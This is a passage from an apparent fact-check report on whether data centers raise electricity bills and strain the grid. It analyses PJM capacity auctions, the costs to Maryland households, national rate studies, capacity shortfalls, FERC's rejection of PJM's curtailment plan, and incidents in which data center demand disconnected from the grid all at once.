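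Beginning with the 2025/26 auction, PJM also changed how it measured capacity. It credited each plant according to how well it expected the plant to perform when the system was under most stress, whereas before it had relied mainly on the plant's record of breakdowns. The raw capacity of the plants and other resources in the auction rose by 11 percent, mostly because the Dominion zone joined, but the capacity that PJM credited fell by 9 percent. PJM restated its own requirement in the new units too, so the fall does not measure a loss of real supply. Still, a change in how PJM rates gas plants can affect the auction more than a year's new construction does. In July 2026, higher ratings for gas plants helped add thousands of megawatts of credited capacity without new construction.

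The market monitor thought the new grading system had serious flaws and had contributed to the price jump. PJM (2024) rejected this, arguing that the price would have hit the cap across the whole region under an alternative that drew on the monitor's recent recommendations.

Customer advocates from four states and Washington, D.C., had a different complaint about the rules. In November 2024 the Joint Consumer Advocates (2024) told federal regulators that prices had set records "despite the existence of adequate supply resources". They objected in particular to how PJM treated "reliability must-run" plants, which their owners want to close but PJM pays to keep open because the local grid needs them. Customers were paying for these plants, yet PJM did not have to count them as supply in the auction. An organization of state regulators estimated that leaving out two such plants, both owned by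 Talen Energy, could add about $14.5 billion to the cost of the next auction, according to Utility Dive. PJM has since begun offering certain must-run plants into the auction at a price of zero and crediting customers with the revenue.

In the most ambitious rival account, *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (August 2026) rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. They concluded that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, and that PJM's design choices were the main cause of higher bills. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells research on the data center industry and the grid, so it has customers who would welcome this conclusion, but it also has the expertise to find a real mistake. PJM's model had been hard for outsiders to inspect, and PJM should respond properly to the errors.

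The estimates of $12 billion from bad modeling and $23.1 billion from data centers can both be roughly right, because the causes overlap. In the invented example, the arrival of a 5-megawatt data center raised the daily cost by $26,500. If someone had also built another 5-megawatt plant and offered its power at $50, the data center would have left the price unchanged, and the daily total would have been $5,250. By that test, the missing plant cost customers $26,250 a day. Tested separately, each cause accounts for nearly the whole increase, so the two amounts add up to about twice what customers lost. Any rerun that removes a single cause from a tight market has this property, including the market monitor's.

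The reruns show that the price would have been much lower without data centers, but they cannot prove that data centers were the only cause. The market monitor said in its July presentation that data centers did not produce all of the increase in capacity costs. There is still good reason to list them first among the causes. According to David Lapp, who heads Maryland's Office of People's Counsel, PJM's own 2026 forecast has demand from everyone else flat or falling for the next ten years. Retirements and clumsy rules would have raised costs much less if demand had not been growing.

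### Capacity is only part of the bill

In the first half of 2026, the total wholesale cost of power in PJM rose 50%, from $76.16 to $114.50 per megawatt-hour. Capacity accounted for about a third of that increase, and energy, the electricity itself, for about three-fifths.

Monitoring Analytics estimated that data centers added $11.11 per megawatt-hour through the capacity market, or 9.7 percent of the total cost in those six months. Through July the figure was $10.48, or 9 percent, according to Utility Dive (2026). That is about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, which is significant but well under a third of the increase in wholesale costs from the year before. On this evidence, it would be badly wrong to blame data centers for the whole increase.

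The estimate leaves out any effect of data centers on energy or transmission prices, which Lapp thinks is a serious omission. In *PJM Board of Managers Annual Meeting* (Lapp 2026), he called energy costs "the unsung villain of data center growth", because data centers run day and night, raising demand at all hours, not just at the peak. This is plausible, since meeting more demand means running plants that cost more to operate, though nobody has published an estimate of this effect as careful as the one for capacity. Energy prices in PJM rose by half in 2025, but fuel and related costs made up 58.5 percent of the increase, according to the market monitor's annual report.

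Wholesale power in PJM cost $191.00 per megawatt-hour in January 2026, the month of the posts that Darren Linvill found. That was more than twice as much as in most of the preceding months. Energy accounted for $155.39 of it and capacity for $15.90. The capacity auction that the campaign cited did raise bills, but if a Maryland family was shocked by its bill that winter, the auction was probably not the main reason, unless a fixed-price contract had shielded the family from the jump in energy prices.

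### Maryland households, and everyone else

The comic strip imitated a Maryland outlet, so Maryland is a good place to test its claim. After the price jump of July 2024, Lapp's office estimated that bills in the state could rise by 2 to 24 percent, Utility Dive reported. The estimate varied with where a customer lived, so the strip's one family could not represent every household in the state.

Baltimore had the highest capacity price in Maryland. At $466.35 per megawatt-day, a 3-kilowatt household there would owe about $42 a month for capacity in 2025/26, compared with $24 in most of the PJM region. A year later the whole region paid the same price, $329.17, so the Baltimore household's charge fell by about $12 while the charge in most other places rose by about $5. Because Baltimore's charge fell while data center forecasts grew, local conditions, including the auction's treatment of must-run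 plants, must have contributed a good deal to its extra cost in 2025/26. The $2 to $5 a month that the Southern Maryland Chronicle reported in 2025 for most Marylanders fits the smaller increase outside Baltimore.

The market monitor attributed 63 percent of the 2025/26 total to data centers, which suggests that they accounted for roughly $15 of the $24 that the 3-kilowatt household paid in most of the region. For 2026/27, the same calculation gives about $13 of $30. Both estimates are a little high because some of the attributed cost is for capacity that the data centers themselves use and buy.

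A second calculation gives a similar result. Lapp told PJM's board that wholesale costs make up about 55 to 70 percent of residential bills across the region. If data centers caused 9.7 percent of wholesale costs in the first half of 2026, they accounted for about 5 to 7 percent of a typical bill through capacity costs alone. That would add about $11 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. These estimates are averages for a region of 67 million people, and suppliers' contracts make it unclear when the costs reach bills, but they suggest that many families pay roughly $10 to $15 more a month.

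Lapp acknowledged that local distribution charges on Maryland bills, which the state regulates, had also been rising steadily. He also accused PJM of making Marylanders pay for power lines that mostly serve data centers in other states. He said Maryland customers would pay $2 billion of the $22 billion cost of recent transmission projects, and his office has filed a complaint with federal regulators. Most of that cost has not yet reached bills, so it cannot explain what people were paying when the campaign began.

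Outside Maryland, the effect depends on how a household gets its power. Where suppliers buy capacity at the auction price and pass it on, as in Maryland and Ohio, customers are exposed to nearly all of the increase once old contracts run out. Where a utility owns its plants, as in West Virginia, it pays the auction price for capacity but may also receive that price for the capacity its plants provide, and state regulators decide how much of the gain goes back to customers. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers* also says the effect on retail bills depends on local utilities and state commissions.

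The comics' claim is partly accurate. Data centers, and especially forecasts of future ones, have added a noticeable amount to many household bills in the PJM region since June 2025. The claim does not apply to earlier bills, because capacity was still cheap, and data centers do not explain most of the recent rise in wholesale costs. The added cost will not disappear if developers abandon their plans, because the July 2026 auction set a price of $325 per megawatt-day through May 2029. Households share the cost because PJM's system "socializes new build costs across all customers", according to the credit rating agency Moody's, quoted in *The AI boom's hidden electricity bill* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

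## Whether the same is true of electricity prices nationwide

Neither Maryland nor PJM appeared in the comic's slogan about how "we" foot the bill, so an American in Oregon or Florida who saw it on X would have taken it as a claim about his own electricity bill. But only about a fifth of Americans live in the PJM region, and the market monitor's estimates do not apply to anyone else. The claim is much weaker for the country as a whole. Through 2024, data centers probably did not raise the average household's rate and may have lowered it a little. The evidence since then is more limited and less reassuring.

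### How a new customer can lower everyone's rate

Much of an electricity bill pays for equipment, such as power plants, lines and transformers, that costs about the same however much power flows through it. The rest is mostly fuel. So, as a simplification:

average rate = (fixed costs ÷ kilowatt-hours sold) + variable cost per kilowatt-hour

Suppose that each year a utility has fixed costs of $800 million and sells 10 terawatt-hours (10 billion kilowatt-hours), spending 4 cents on fuel for each kilowatt-hour. A new data center then uses another terawatt-hour a year, about what one running continuously at 115 megawatts would use.

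| Case | Fixed costs | Sales | Fixed cost per kWh | Variable cost per kWh | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $800 million | 10 TWh | 8.0¢ | 4.0¢ | 12.0¢ |
| No new equipment needed | $800 million | 11 TWh | 7.3¢ | 4.0¢ | 11.3¢ |
| $80 million of new equipment | $880 million | 11 TWh | 8.0¢ | 4.0¢ | 12.0¢ |
| $200 million of new equipment | $1,000 million | 11 TWh | 9.1¢ | 4.0¢ | 13.1¢ |
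| No new equipment, costlier power | $800 million | 11 TWh | 7.3¢ | 5.0¢ | 12.3¢ |

The data center contributes 8 cents toward fixed costs on each of its billion kilowatt-hours, so the break-even point is $80 million a year. If serving it costs less than that, everyone's rate falls.

The last row is closer to what happens in a wholesale market. If the data center forces the region to run more expensive plants, the higher price applies to all 11 terawatt-hours. Joseph Bowring, PJM's market monitor, said at a March event, transcribed in Brookings' *Why Are Electricity Prices Rising in the US* (2026), that prices rise with demand when the marginal cost (the cost of the next megawatt) is higher than the average cost. This is the case in PJM because the region has no spare capacity and the next megawatt requires a new turbine.

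Elsewhere the answer depends on how much spare capacity the grid has left. Brendan Pierpont of Energy Innovation, a think tank, said at the same event that the country's power lines might run at 40 percent of their capacity on average, which leaves many hours to sell more power. But he thought data center developers had already used most of the places where the grid could serve them without new construction.

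The formula also gives only an average. A household's rate depends on how regulators divide the costs, and some states now set special rates for large loads.

### Prices in the states with the most data centers

Household electricity has become more expensive almost everywhere, but the size of the increase depends on which dates are compared and whether the figure is adjusted for inflation. In a PolitiFact fact-check, *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?*, McCullough (2026) calculated from federal data that the average residential price rose 42 percent between March 2021 and March 2026. USAFacts' *Are AI data centers driving up your electric bill?* (2026) compared the annual averages for 2021 and 2025 and found a rise of 27 percent, or 6.8 percent after inflation.

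The national trend in electricity prices seems to have changed in 2025. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026), a Columbia University literature review partly funded by Google's charitable arm, found that average prices roughly tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024. But in 2025 residential prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federally funded research center, estimated that retail prices rose 2.5 percent after inflation that year, according to E&E News' *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*.

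Electricity prices have not risen most in the states with the most data centers, as they should have if data centers were the main cause. Texas and Virginia together have about 41 percent of the country's data center capacity, but according to USAFacts, residential prices in both rose less than in the average state between December 2022 and December 2025. Iowa is also among the ten states with the most capacity, and its prices fell in real terms between 2019 and 2025. The largest increases since 2022 were in Washington, D.C., New Jersey and Maine. Across all the states, USAFacts found no statistically significant relationship between data center capacity and price changes.

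The Berkeley laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, had earlier studied growth in total electricity demand. According to the American Public Power Association's summary, real prices from 2019 to 2024 fell in the states where demand grew fastest and generally rose where it shrank, as one would expect from the second row of the table.

Causation could also run the other way, from prices to demand. High prices can shrink demand by driving factories away and encouraging people to put solar panels on their roofs. Data center developers may also choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. Ryan Wiser, who leads the Berkeley work, has not treated the pattern as a rule. *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* (Wiser, 2025) has the subtitle "It could go either way: it's not preordained!"

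### Separating cause from coincidence

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to solve this problem. Two of the three researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities largely fund. The researchers needed something that affects where companies build data centers but has no other connection to electricity prices, and they chose the 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Fiber-optic cables tend to run along the interstates, and companies tend to build data centers near the cables. The method predicts each state's data center growth from the length of highway planned there, then checks whether the predicted growth is associated with higher or lower electricity rates, after allowing for population, economic output, region and year.

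They estimated that a 10 percent increase in data center capacity lowered residential rates by about 0.4 percent between 2015 and 2024, with a statistical range of roughly 0.1 to 1.2 percent. They concluded that data center growth from 2019 to 2024 lowered the average residential customer's rate by 6 percent, but they based that figure on the estimate for the whole decade. Their estimate for 2019 to 2024 alone is half as large, which suggests a reduction closer to 3 percent.

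The finding that data centers did not raise average rates in those years is fairly solid, because none of the paper's main comparisons shows an increase. The size of the reduction is much less certain. A simpler comparison within states gives an effect about a tenth as large, and a test of the first year or so gives zero. Highway mileage is only a moderately good predictor of data centers in the main analysis. States with a lot of highway for their population also tend to be big and thinly settled, with cheap land and often good wind, which could affect electricity prices independently of data centers.

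Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. They built a model that meets each hour's demand from the cheapest available power plants, ran it with and without data centers, and found that data centers had raised wholesale prices by 2 to 6 percent nationwide. By the third quarter of 2025, this came to $0.50 to $2.00 per megawatt-hour. A household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay at most $2 more a month if its supplier passed on the full increase.

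The two papers are compatible because they study different situations. Kay and colleagues model removing the data centers while keeping every power plant in place, so the drop in demand almost certainly lowers prices. Watten and colleagues measure what happened over years in which utilities built new plants and lines and spread the cost over more sales. The Dallas model also leaves out capacity payments and the cost of wires. It is more useful for understanding the short run, while the EPRI paper is more useful for periods when construction keeps up with demand.

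The consulting firm E3 reports in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) that a Georgia Tech working paper found a small average increase in retail rates in a subset of counties after their first data center arrived. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, funded E3's report, so E3 had no obvious reason to mention an unfavorable result unless it took the result seriously.

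### Wires, storms, fires and gas

Spending on local distribution helped raise electricity bills across much of the country. Utilities' annual investment in it rose by 160 percent between 2003 and 2023, to $50.9 billion, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues. Most of this investment did not go toward serving new customers. Pierpont cited an industry survey in which about a third of distribution investment went to protecting the grid against storms and other hazards, and another third to replacing old equipment.

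California is the clearest example. The state's average electricity price rose by 40 percent from 2019 to 2024, although data centers there grew only modestly. EPRI (2026) attributes the increase mainly to wildfires. Wildfire costs now make up about 17 percent of what the state's utilities collect, or roughly 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity demand in California has been falling, and Wiser told the Brookings audience that the heads of its big utilities would welcome data centers because the new customers would help pay for the existing grid.

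In Maine, repairs after the winter storms of 2024 cost the average Central Maine Power household about $20 a month, more than the $10 to $15 that data centers probably add to many bills in the PJM region. In Florida, the 2024 hurricanes added 1.2 to 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to residential prices.

Natural gas prices affect electricity prices in nearly every state that burns a lot of gas. Gas prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Pierpont said that a spike lasting about a year can raise bills for several years because utilities recover the cost gradually. Data centers also use gas indirectly, through the power plants that supply them. Watten and colleagues estimated that this use made up about 2 percent of US gas consumption in 2024 and expected it to have a small effect on gas prices. Their method could not measure that effect because a higher national gas price would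 affect states both with and without data centers.

State clean-energy policies have also raised prices in parts of the Northeast, where wind and sunshine are less plentiful. Data centers could still raise bills in a particular place, but because other factors do too, a higher bill alone is poor evidence that a data center caused it.

### Why PJM can differ from the national average

The national studies and the PJM figures disagree partly because they cover different periods. The EPRI study and the first Berkeley study both end in 2024, so neither covers the rise in PJM's capacity charges that began in June 2025. The newer Berkeley work, which runs through 2025, found that PJM's capacity auction had contributed to higher retail prices, particularly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

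Averaged over the whole country, the 1 cent per kilowatt-hour that data centers added to PJM's wholesale costs is about a fifth of a cent, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of hurricanes and wildfires on prices. Households in PJM's region, such as those in Baltimore, still pay their full share of the increase.

Comparing states can also hide the effect completely. If data centers in Virginia raise the cost of capacity across PJM, households in Virginia and Delaware might each pay 1 cent more. Virginia has many data centers and Delaware has very few, but because their prices rose equally, comparing them would suggest that data centers made no difference. Abe Silverman, an energy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, described Delaware's actual situation to the Brookings audience in similar terms. USAFacts acknowledges the problem. Watten and colleagues tested for effects on neighboring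 states, but the test was inconclusive because highway mileage was a poor predictor of the neighbors' data centers. They also left out households that buy their power and its delivery from separate companies, as many in Maryland and Ohio do.

Texas shows that data centers can arrive in large numbers without a jump in prices like PJM's. The state has no capacity auction, and its power plants earn their money by selling energy, at prices that can reach $5,000 per megawatt-hour when supply is short. Kay and colleagues found that data centers had added less than $1 per megawatt-hour to Texas wholesale prices, compared with about $5 in the region that includes Virginia, and they credited the state's rapid construction of new supply. Mahesh, Eliahou Ontiveros and Pandey (2026) went further in *Are AI Datacenters Increasing Electric Bills for American Households?*, writing that "the fault is government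 policy, not AI." The research firm SemiAnalysis produced the article with a futures broker.

The capacity auction alone does not explain PJM's high prices, because PJM held such auctions for years without prices like these. The main change was in the forecast of demand from data centers. Still, the comparison shows that the same demand costs households more under some market rules than under others. It also suggests that a slogan about electricity prices could have been true in Maryland but nearly false in Texas at the same time.

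Electricity in Texas may not stay cheap. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled what would happen if all 371 data center projects announced in the state were finished by 2030. In their main case, household power would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May through October, or about $16 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. About two-thirds of the increase would come from higher wholesale prices and the rest from new transmission. If companies could build gas plants beside the data centers, the increase would fall to 0.92 cents. Developers will probably not build everything they have announced, but in this model a quarter of the new demand was enough to cause 60 percent of the rise in wholesale prices.

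National forecasts also show prices rising. Kay and colleagues calculated that data centers could raise wholesale prices by about 20 percent by 2028 with moderate construction, and by 50 percent if developers build everything proposed and use it heavily. *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation* (Kay, Kilian and Taylor 2026) puts the effect on overall consumer inflation in 2030 at between 0.04 and 0.13 percentage points, which is small for the economy but noticeable on an electricity bill. The Dallas Fed has warned that past prices offer little guidance in a market that is changing this much. The EPRI paper similarly cautions that gas turbines and transformers are scarce and expensive, and that growth in demand raises rates if new equipment costs more than the old average.

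### The 267 percent and 6.9 percent figures

Some press coverage of the campaign relied on a single number to judge whether its claim was true. TechSpot reported in June that the price increases were real, citing Bloomberg's finding that prices had risen by up to 267 percent in areas near data centers. The number is genuine, but it does not measure household bills.

Bloomberg had looked at nodes, the thousands of points on the grid that each have their own wholesale price. At some nodes near data centers, the price in April 2025 was 267 percent higher than in April 2020. Tom's Hardware's headline, *Data center boom sends some wholesale electricity prices soaring up to 267%*, included the qualifiers "some" and "wholesale", but others left them out. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in June 2026 that people living near large data centers had seen their electricity bills rise by as much as 267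 percent, a claim McCullough rated "Mostly False". Warren's office pointed to reports by CBS News and Fortune that had made the same mistake.

Wholesale prices affect only the supply part of a bill, which the Yale economist Kenneth Gillingham told McCullough makes up about 30 to 50 percent of the total. If that was the share at the start, and a supplier bought all its power at the worst node and passed on the full 267 percent increase, the bill would have risen by 80 to 134 percent. Suppliers buy from many places and often years ahead, so the real effect would normally be much smaller. Maryland's average residential price rose 74 percent between March 2021 and March 2026, from all causes. The starting date also matters, because wholesale power was unusually cheap in April 2020, the first full month of pandemic lockdowns. The 267 percent is the total change in a price near a data center, so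 it includes whatever change gas prices and congested power lines would have caused anyway.

In its report on X's disclosure, Engadget cited a different number from Goldman Sachs, which put the rise in electricity prices at 6.9 percent in the year to February 2026. That figure covers increases from every cause, including storms, wires and gas, but it reads like an estimate of large data centers' effect because it follows a mention of legitimate concerns about power costs near them. It is close to the 7 percent rise in retail prices that Fortune (2026) reported for 2025.

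One of Goldman's forecasts changed meaning in the same way. In February, Fortune reported that the bank expected consumer electricity prices to rise 6 percent from 2026 to 2027 and 3 percent the year after, when cheaper natural gas would slow the increase. By July, Fortune was describing the same figures as the amount the AI buildout would add to electricity costs. But cheaper gas explained the smaller second increase, so the forecast must have covered more than the buildout's effect.

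Based on the Dallas model, data centers added roughly 0.6 to 3 percent to the average American's bill through energy prices, assuming they raised wholesale prices by 2 to 6 percent and supply is 30 to 50 percent of a bill. That increase built up over all the years companies were opening data centers, while the 6.9 percent is the change in a single year. The estimate leaves out capacity charges, so it is too low for a household in Maryland.

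## Whether data centers strain the power grid

X said that the accounts accused data centers of straining the grid, but the published posts give little detail on this theme, and much less than on bills. No published comic explains how a data center strains the grid, so the accusation could mean several things and is too general to check exactly.

Data centers can strain the grid in three ways. A region may have too few power plants to meet demand in its hottest or coldest hours. The power lines into a district full of data centers may be unable to carry all the power they need. Many data centers may also disconnect themselves within seconds, upsetting the voltage and frequency of the surrounding grid. Mass disconnections have already happened, while the supply shortage that PJM has documented in detail is for future years.

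### How short of power plants PJM is

PJM buys capacity to meet a target called the reliability requirement. It sets the target so that supply should fall short on no more than one day in ten years, on average. PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* gives the formula, which in plain terms is:

reliability requirement = forecast peak demand × (1 + reserve margin) × average plant rating

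The reserve margin, which is extra capacity for extreme weather and breakdowns, is 20 percent for 2028/29. PJM credits plants with an average of about 78 percent of their full output. With a forecast peak of about 166,000 megawatts, these figures produce a requirement of 156,013 megawatts. The requirement is lower than the peak only because PJM measures it in credited output rather than full output.

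The December 2025 auction left PJM 6,623 megawatts short of its requirement, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025). PJM also gives a lower figure of 6,517 megawatts, which allows for customers who have agreed to cut their use when prices are high. No earlier auction had left the whole region short. In July 2026, PJM (2026) announced a shortfall of 6,831 megawatts, or 4.4 percent of the requirement. The table, based on PJM's report on the July auction, shows how the reserves shrank.

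| Delivery year (from June) | Target reserve margin | Margin secured | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019/20 | 16.0% | 22.4% | +6.4 |
| 2024/25 | 17.7% | 20.4% | +2.7 |
| 2025/26 | 17.8% | 18.5% | +0.7 |
| 2026/27 | 18.6% | 18.9% | +0.3 |
| 2027/28 | 20.0% | 14.9% | −5.1 |
| 2028/29 | 20.0% | 14.7% | −5.3 |

PJM changed how it rates plants in 2025/26, so the first two rows are only roughly comparable with the rest. The last four rows show the shortage beginning in June 2027. When the accounts posted in January 2026, and when X exposed them in August, the capacity PJM had bought for the current year at each point still barely met its standard. A post could fairly have warned about the next few years, but it would have been wrong by that standard to say that the region already had too little capacity.

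Missing the target makes a blackout more likely but not certain. PJM wrote that it would have to operate with "slimmer reserves" and more risk, but might still serve everyone reliably. If supply fell short in some hour, PJM would have utilities cut off groups of customers in turn to keep the rest of the grid running.

Lifting the price cap would not have closed the gap in either auction. In December, sellers offered about 810 megawatts at prices above the cap, an eighth of what PJM lacked. In July, sellers offered about 1,280 megawatts that PJM did not buy, less than a fifth of the gap. A higher price might still bring more plants in later years.

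### The record peak of July 2026

Lichtenberg reported that demand in the PJM region reached 168.2 gigawatts on July 2, 2026, nearly 3 gigawatts above the previous record, set almost two decades earlier. It was also about 2 gigawatts above the peak PJM was planning for in 2028/29. PJM plans for typical weather and keeps reserves partly for unusual heat, so demand exceeding the forecast on one very hot day does not prove that the forecast is too low.

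Air conditioning creates the summer peak in electricity demand, and data centers raise the baseline. According to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026), data centers account for more than 7 percent of the region's energy use, and over 90 percent of their demand is continuous. The market monitor counted 4,101 megawatts of existing data centers in the forecast for 2026/27. If they were drawing about that much on July 2, demand without them would have been about 164 gigawatts and would not have broken the old record. This rough calculation suggests that existing data centers already matter on the hottest days.

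The grid's riskiest hours may eventually come in winter. PJM expects winter peaks to grow by 2.7 percent a year over the next two decades, compared with 2.4 percent for summer peaks. Winter demand tends to peak around dawn, when solar panels produce little.

### Forecasts of data centers that may never open

The shortage is calculated by comparing supply from power plants with forecast demand, and the forecast depends heavily on what utilities tell PJM. *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2025) describes the yearly process. In July, PJM asks for information about large customers that could change the forecast. Utilities present their adjustment requests in September, PJM decides in the autumn which to accept, and it publishes the forecast in January.

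A utility knows which developers have approached it but may not know where else they have applied. A developer planning one 500-megawatt data center might ask utilities in Ohio, Pennsylvania and Virginia for service. If all three requests passed PJM's review, PJM would count that one data center as 1,500 megawatts in its forecast. In July 2026 PJM proposed a registry recording each large load's location, opening date and planned growth, partly to improve its forecasts. This suggests that PJM could not rule out such duplicates with the information it had.

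The forecasts have changed quickly. In 2021, PJM forecast that summer peak demand would grow by 0.3 percent a year over the following decade, but in 2026 it forecast 3.6 percent a year, or nearly 66 gigawatts over ten years, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation*. In the autumn of 2026, utilities lowered their forecasts for large loads. If PJM's special purchase of capacity shrinks as much as the analysts Howland cited thought possible, most of the shortage will disappear without new power plants.

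In *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the extra time to build and urged PJM to check utilities' requests more strictly. It also pointed out that some utilities had used the auction results to argue that states should let them own power plants again. Those utilities benefit when supply looks short, which is a reason to check their numbers but not evidence that they inflated them.

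The worry about a capacity shortage is sound, even though 6,831 megawatts is a poor prediction of how much capacity PJM will lack in 2028. PJM says in its five-year strategy, quoted in Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*, that stress on the system may increase through 2031 even if AI falls short of expectations, because so many data centers are already under construction. The market monitor, a sharp critic of the forecasts, still called data centers "the primary reason" for the tight market and the December shortfall, according to Maize in *Ebbs and flows amid the AI deluge*.

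### Why new plants have not filled the gap

PJM's region lost its spare capacity before the data centers arrived. Owners closed about 54 gigawatts of plants between 2011 and 2023, roughly the capacity of the whole New York grid. New gas plants replaced many of the old coal plants, but demand was flat, so companies had little reason to build more.

According to PJM, a gigawatt of new data center demand can appear within 12 to 18 months, but a large power plant takes much longer to build. The new supply that cleared PJM's July 2026 auction totaled 525 megawatts, which equaled about a thirteenth of the shortfall. Only 317 megawatts came from new plants, and the rest came from upgrades to existing plants. PJM held the auction 23 months before the delivery year instead of the usual three-plus years, so developers had little time to respond to the price.

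PJM answers criticism of its slow approvals by pointing out that developers have ended signed connection agreements for about 24 gigawatts of projects since 2020, including 13.5 gigawatts of natural gas.

But the same PJM report contains good evidence for the critics. A plant due to open by June 2027 would probably have applied to connect between 2015 and 2021, when PJM studied requests one at a time. PJM now studies projects in groups, which should take one or two years. The reform may well work, but it came too late for these auctions. PJM deserves part of the blame for the shortage it now attributes mainly to data centers.

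In August 2026, PJM accepted 715 proposed power projects for study under its new process. Their combined capacity is 201.5 gigawatts, about half of it gas. That far exceeds the region's shortfall, but plans for power plants can be as speculative as plans for data centers, and many projects PJM approved earlier have stalled.

### The plan to cut new data centers first

A data center that can reduce its demand during the few hours of the year when supply is tightest requires much less new capacity. The market monitor counted 16,436 megawatts of expected new data centers in the 2028/29 forecast. If all of them could cut their grid use by a little under half whenever supply ran short, the July gap would close. They could do this by postponing some computing or running their own backup generators.

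It is less certain that data centers would cut their power use. PJM says that AI computing appears to be more flexible than traditional data center work, but it wants the industry to provide better evidence. Maize reports that the Data Center Coalition told the Wall Street Journal that data centers also serve hospitals and banks and need to run continuously. OpenAI has been more accommodating about a planned data center in Georgia, outside PJM. The blogger Manton Reece quoted its promise to "proactively reduce its power consumption before residential customers are impacted". A promise about one site is weak evidence about the industry, but it shows that a large AI company considers such cuts practical.

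PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026), dated July 27, proposed a rule that during a shortage, new large loads without enough new capacity of their own should cut their demand before other customers do. On August 13, PJM filed the details with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power markets.

As Power Magazine explained, the rule would have applied only to loads of at least 50 megawatts that began service after June 1, 2027, and only to the part of their demand that new capacity did not cover. PJM would first have used its available plants and reduced some exports of power. It would then have ordered the new data centers to cut back before calling on existing customers who are paid to reduce their use in an emergency. The data centers would normally have been paid too.

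In the passage Reece quoted, TechCrunch reported that PJM "will cut off data centers and other large users during power shortages". This overstated the plan, which exempted data centers already in operation and still needed FERC's approval.

On October 9, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan, including the rule on cutting power to data centers (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The commission said the proposal intruded on the states' authority and might discriminate against some customers. Federal law leaves retail sales of electricity to the states, and a data center is usually a retail customer of its local utility. *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), a news item from the Society of Environmental Journalists, concluded that the matter was now largely up to the states.

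FERC had already rejected a stricter proposal in March. The market monitor had asked FERC to rule that PJM could refuse service to large loads it could not serve reliably, but FERC found that the monitor had not shown that PJM needed this authority, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026).

On November 16, PJM filed a different proposal, to study connection requests from large loads and power plants in a single one-year review. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) describes it as one of several such filings by grid operators. A joint review might help PJM connect data centers and plants at the same pace, but it would not determine who loses power first. After the October ruling, PJM still has no regional rule for cutting power to new data centers before households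 when it has to reduce demand.

### Crowded lines near data centers

A region with plenty of power plants can still have trouble delivering the power. Transmission lines heat up and sag as they carry more electricity, so each line can safely carry only so much. Operators also keep some capacity spare so that if one line fails, the others can carry its power.

Suppose two lines, each able to carry 500 megawatts, supply a district. The district can safely draw only 500 megawatts in total, because either line might fail. If it already uses 400 megawatts, a new 200-megawatt data center requires a third line, larger lines, or a nearby power plant.

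There is less public evidence about transmission lines than about supply. PJM reported that late transmission projects had significantly affected how much power three areas could import in the July auction. These areas included the Dominion zone, where northern Virginia's data centers are, and a zone that includes Baltimore and the Maryland suburbs of Washington. But the import limits did not affect the price anywhere, because PJM bought nearly everything on offer and the whole region was short.

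In *Mitigating Energy Cost Impacts*, Glatz (2026) told a National Academies meeting on affordability that growth in data centers required significant new transmission. PJM, which treated northern Virginia as a local problem in 2024, now says the growth is spreading across its territory. This does not mean that the lines are about to fail, because planners who expect an overload can delay a connection, build a line or run a more expensive plant nearby. People are therefore more likely to notice higher costs and slower construction than a blackout.

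### When data centers disconnect all at once

On the evening of July 10, 2024, surge-protection equipment failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia. Each time automatic switches tried to restore the line, the voltage briefly dipped again, for a total of six dips in 82 seconds. Protection systems at dozens of data centers switched them to backup power, which removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid, slightly more than the planned Michigan campus would use.

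Suddenly losing a large load can strain the grid because power plants are then producing too much electricity, which pushes the grid's frequency above its normal 60 cycles per second. Voltage rises as well, and if either rises too far, power plants and other equipment may shut down to prevent damage. In a 2024 incident, the frequency rose only slightly, and operators brought the voltage down by switching off equipment that had been supporting it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, later reviewed the incident and found that all the lost demand had come from data centers.

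The eastern and Texas grids have suddenly lost 1,000 megawatts or more of demand several times, according to Developments Today's *Grid planners are confronting a new reliability risk from very large loads*. NERC (2026) wrote that existing planning studies had not predicted such losses. EE Power's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* explains that backup power supplies, cooling equipment and protective settings can all cut a data center's demand during a brief disturbance, possibly too quickly for planners' models to capture.

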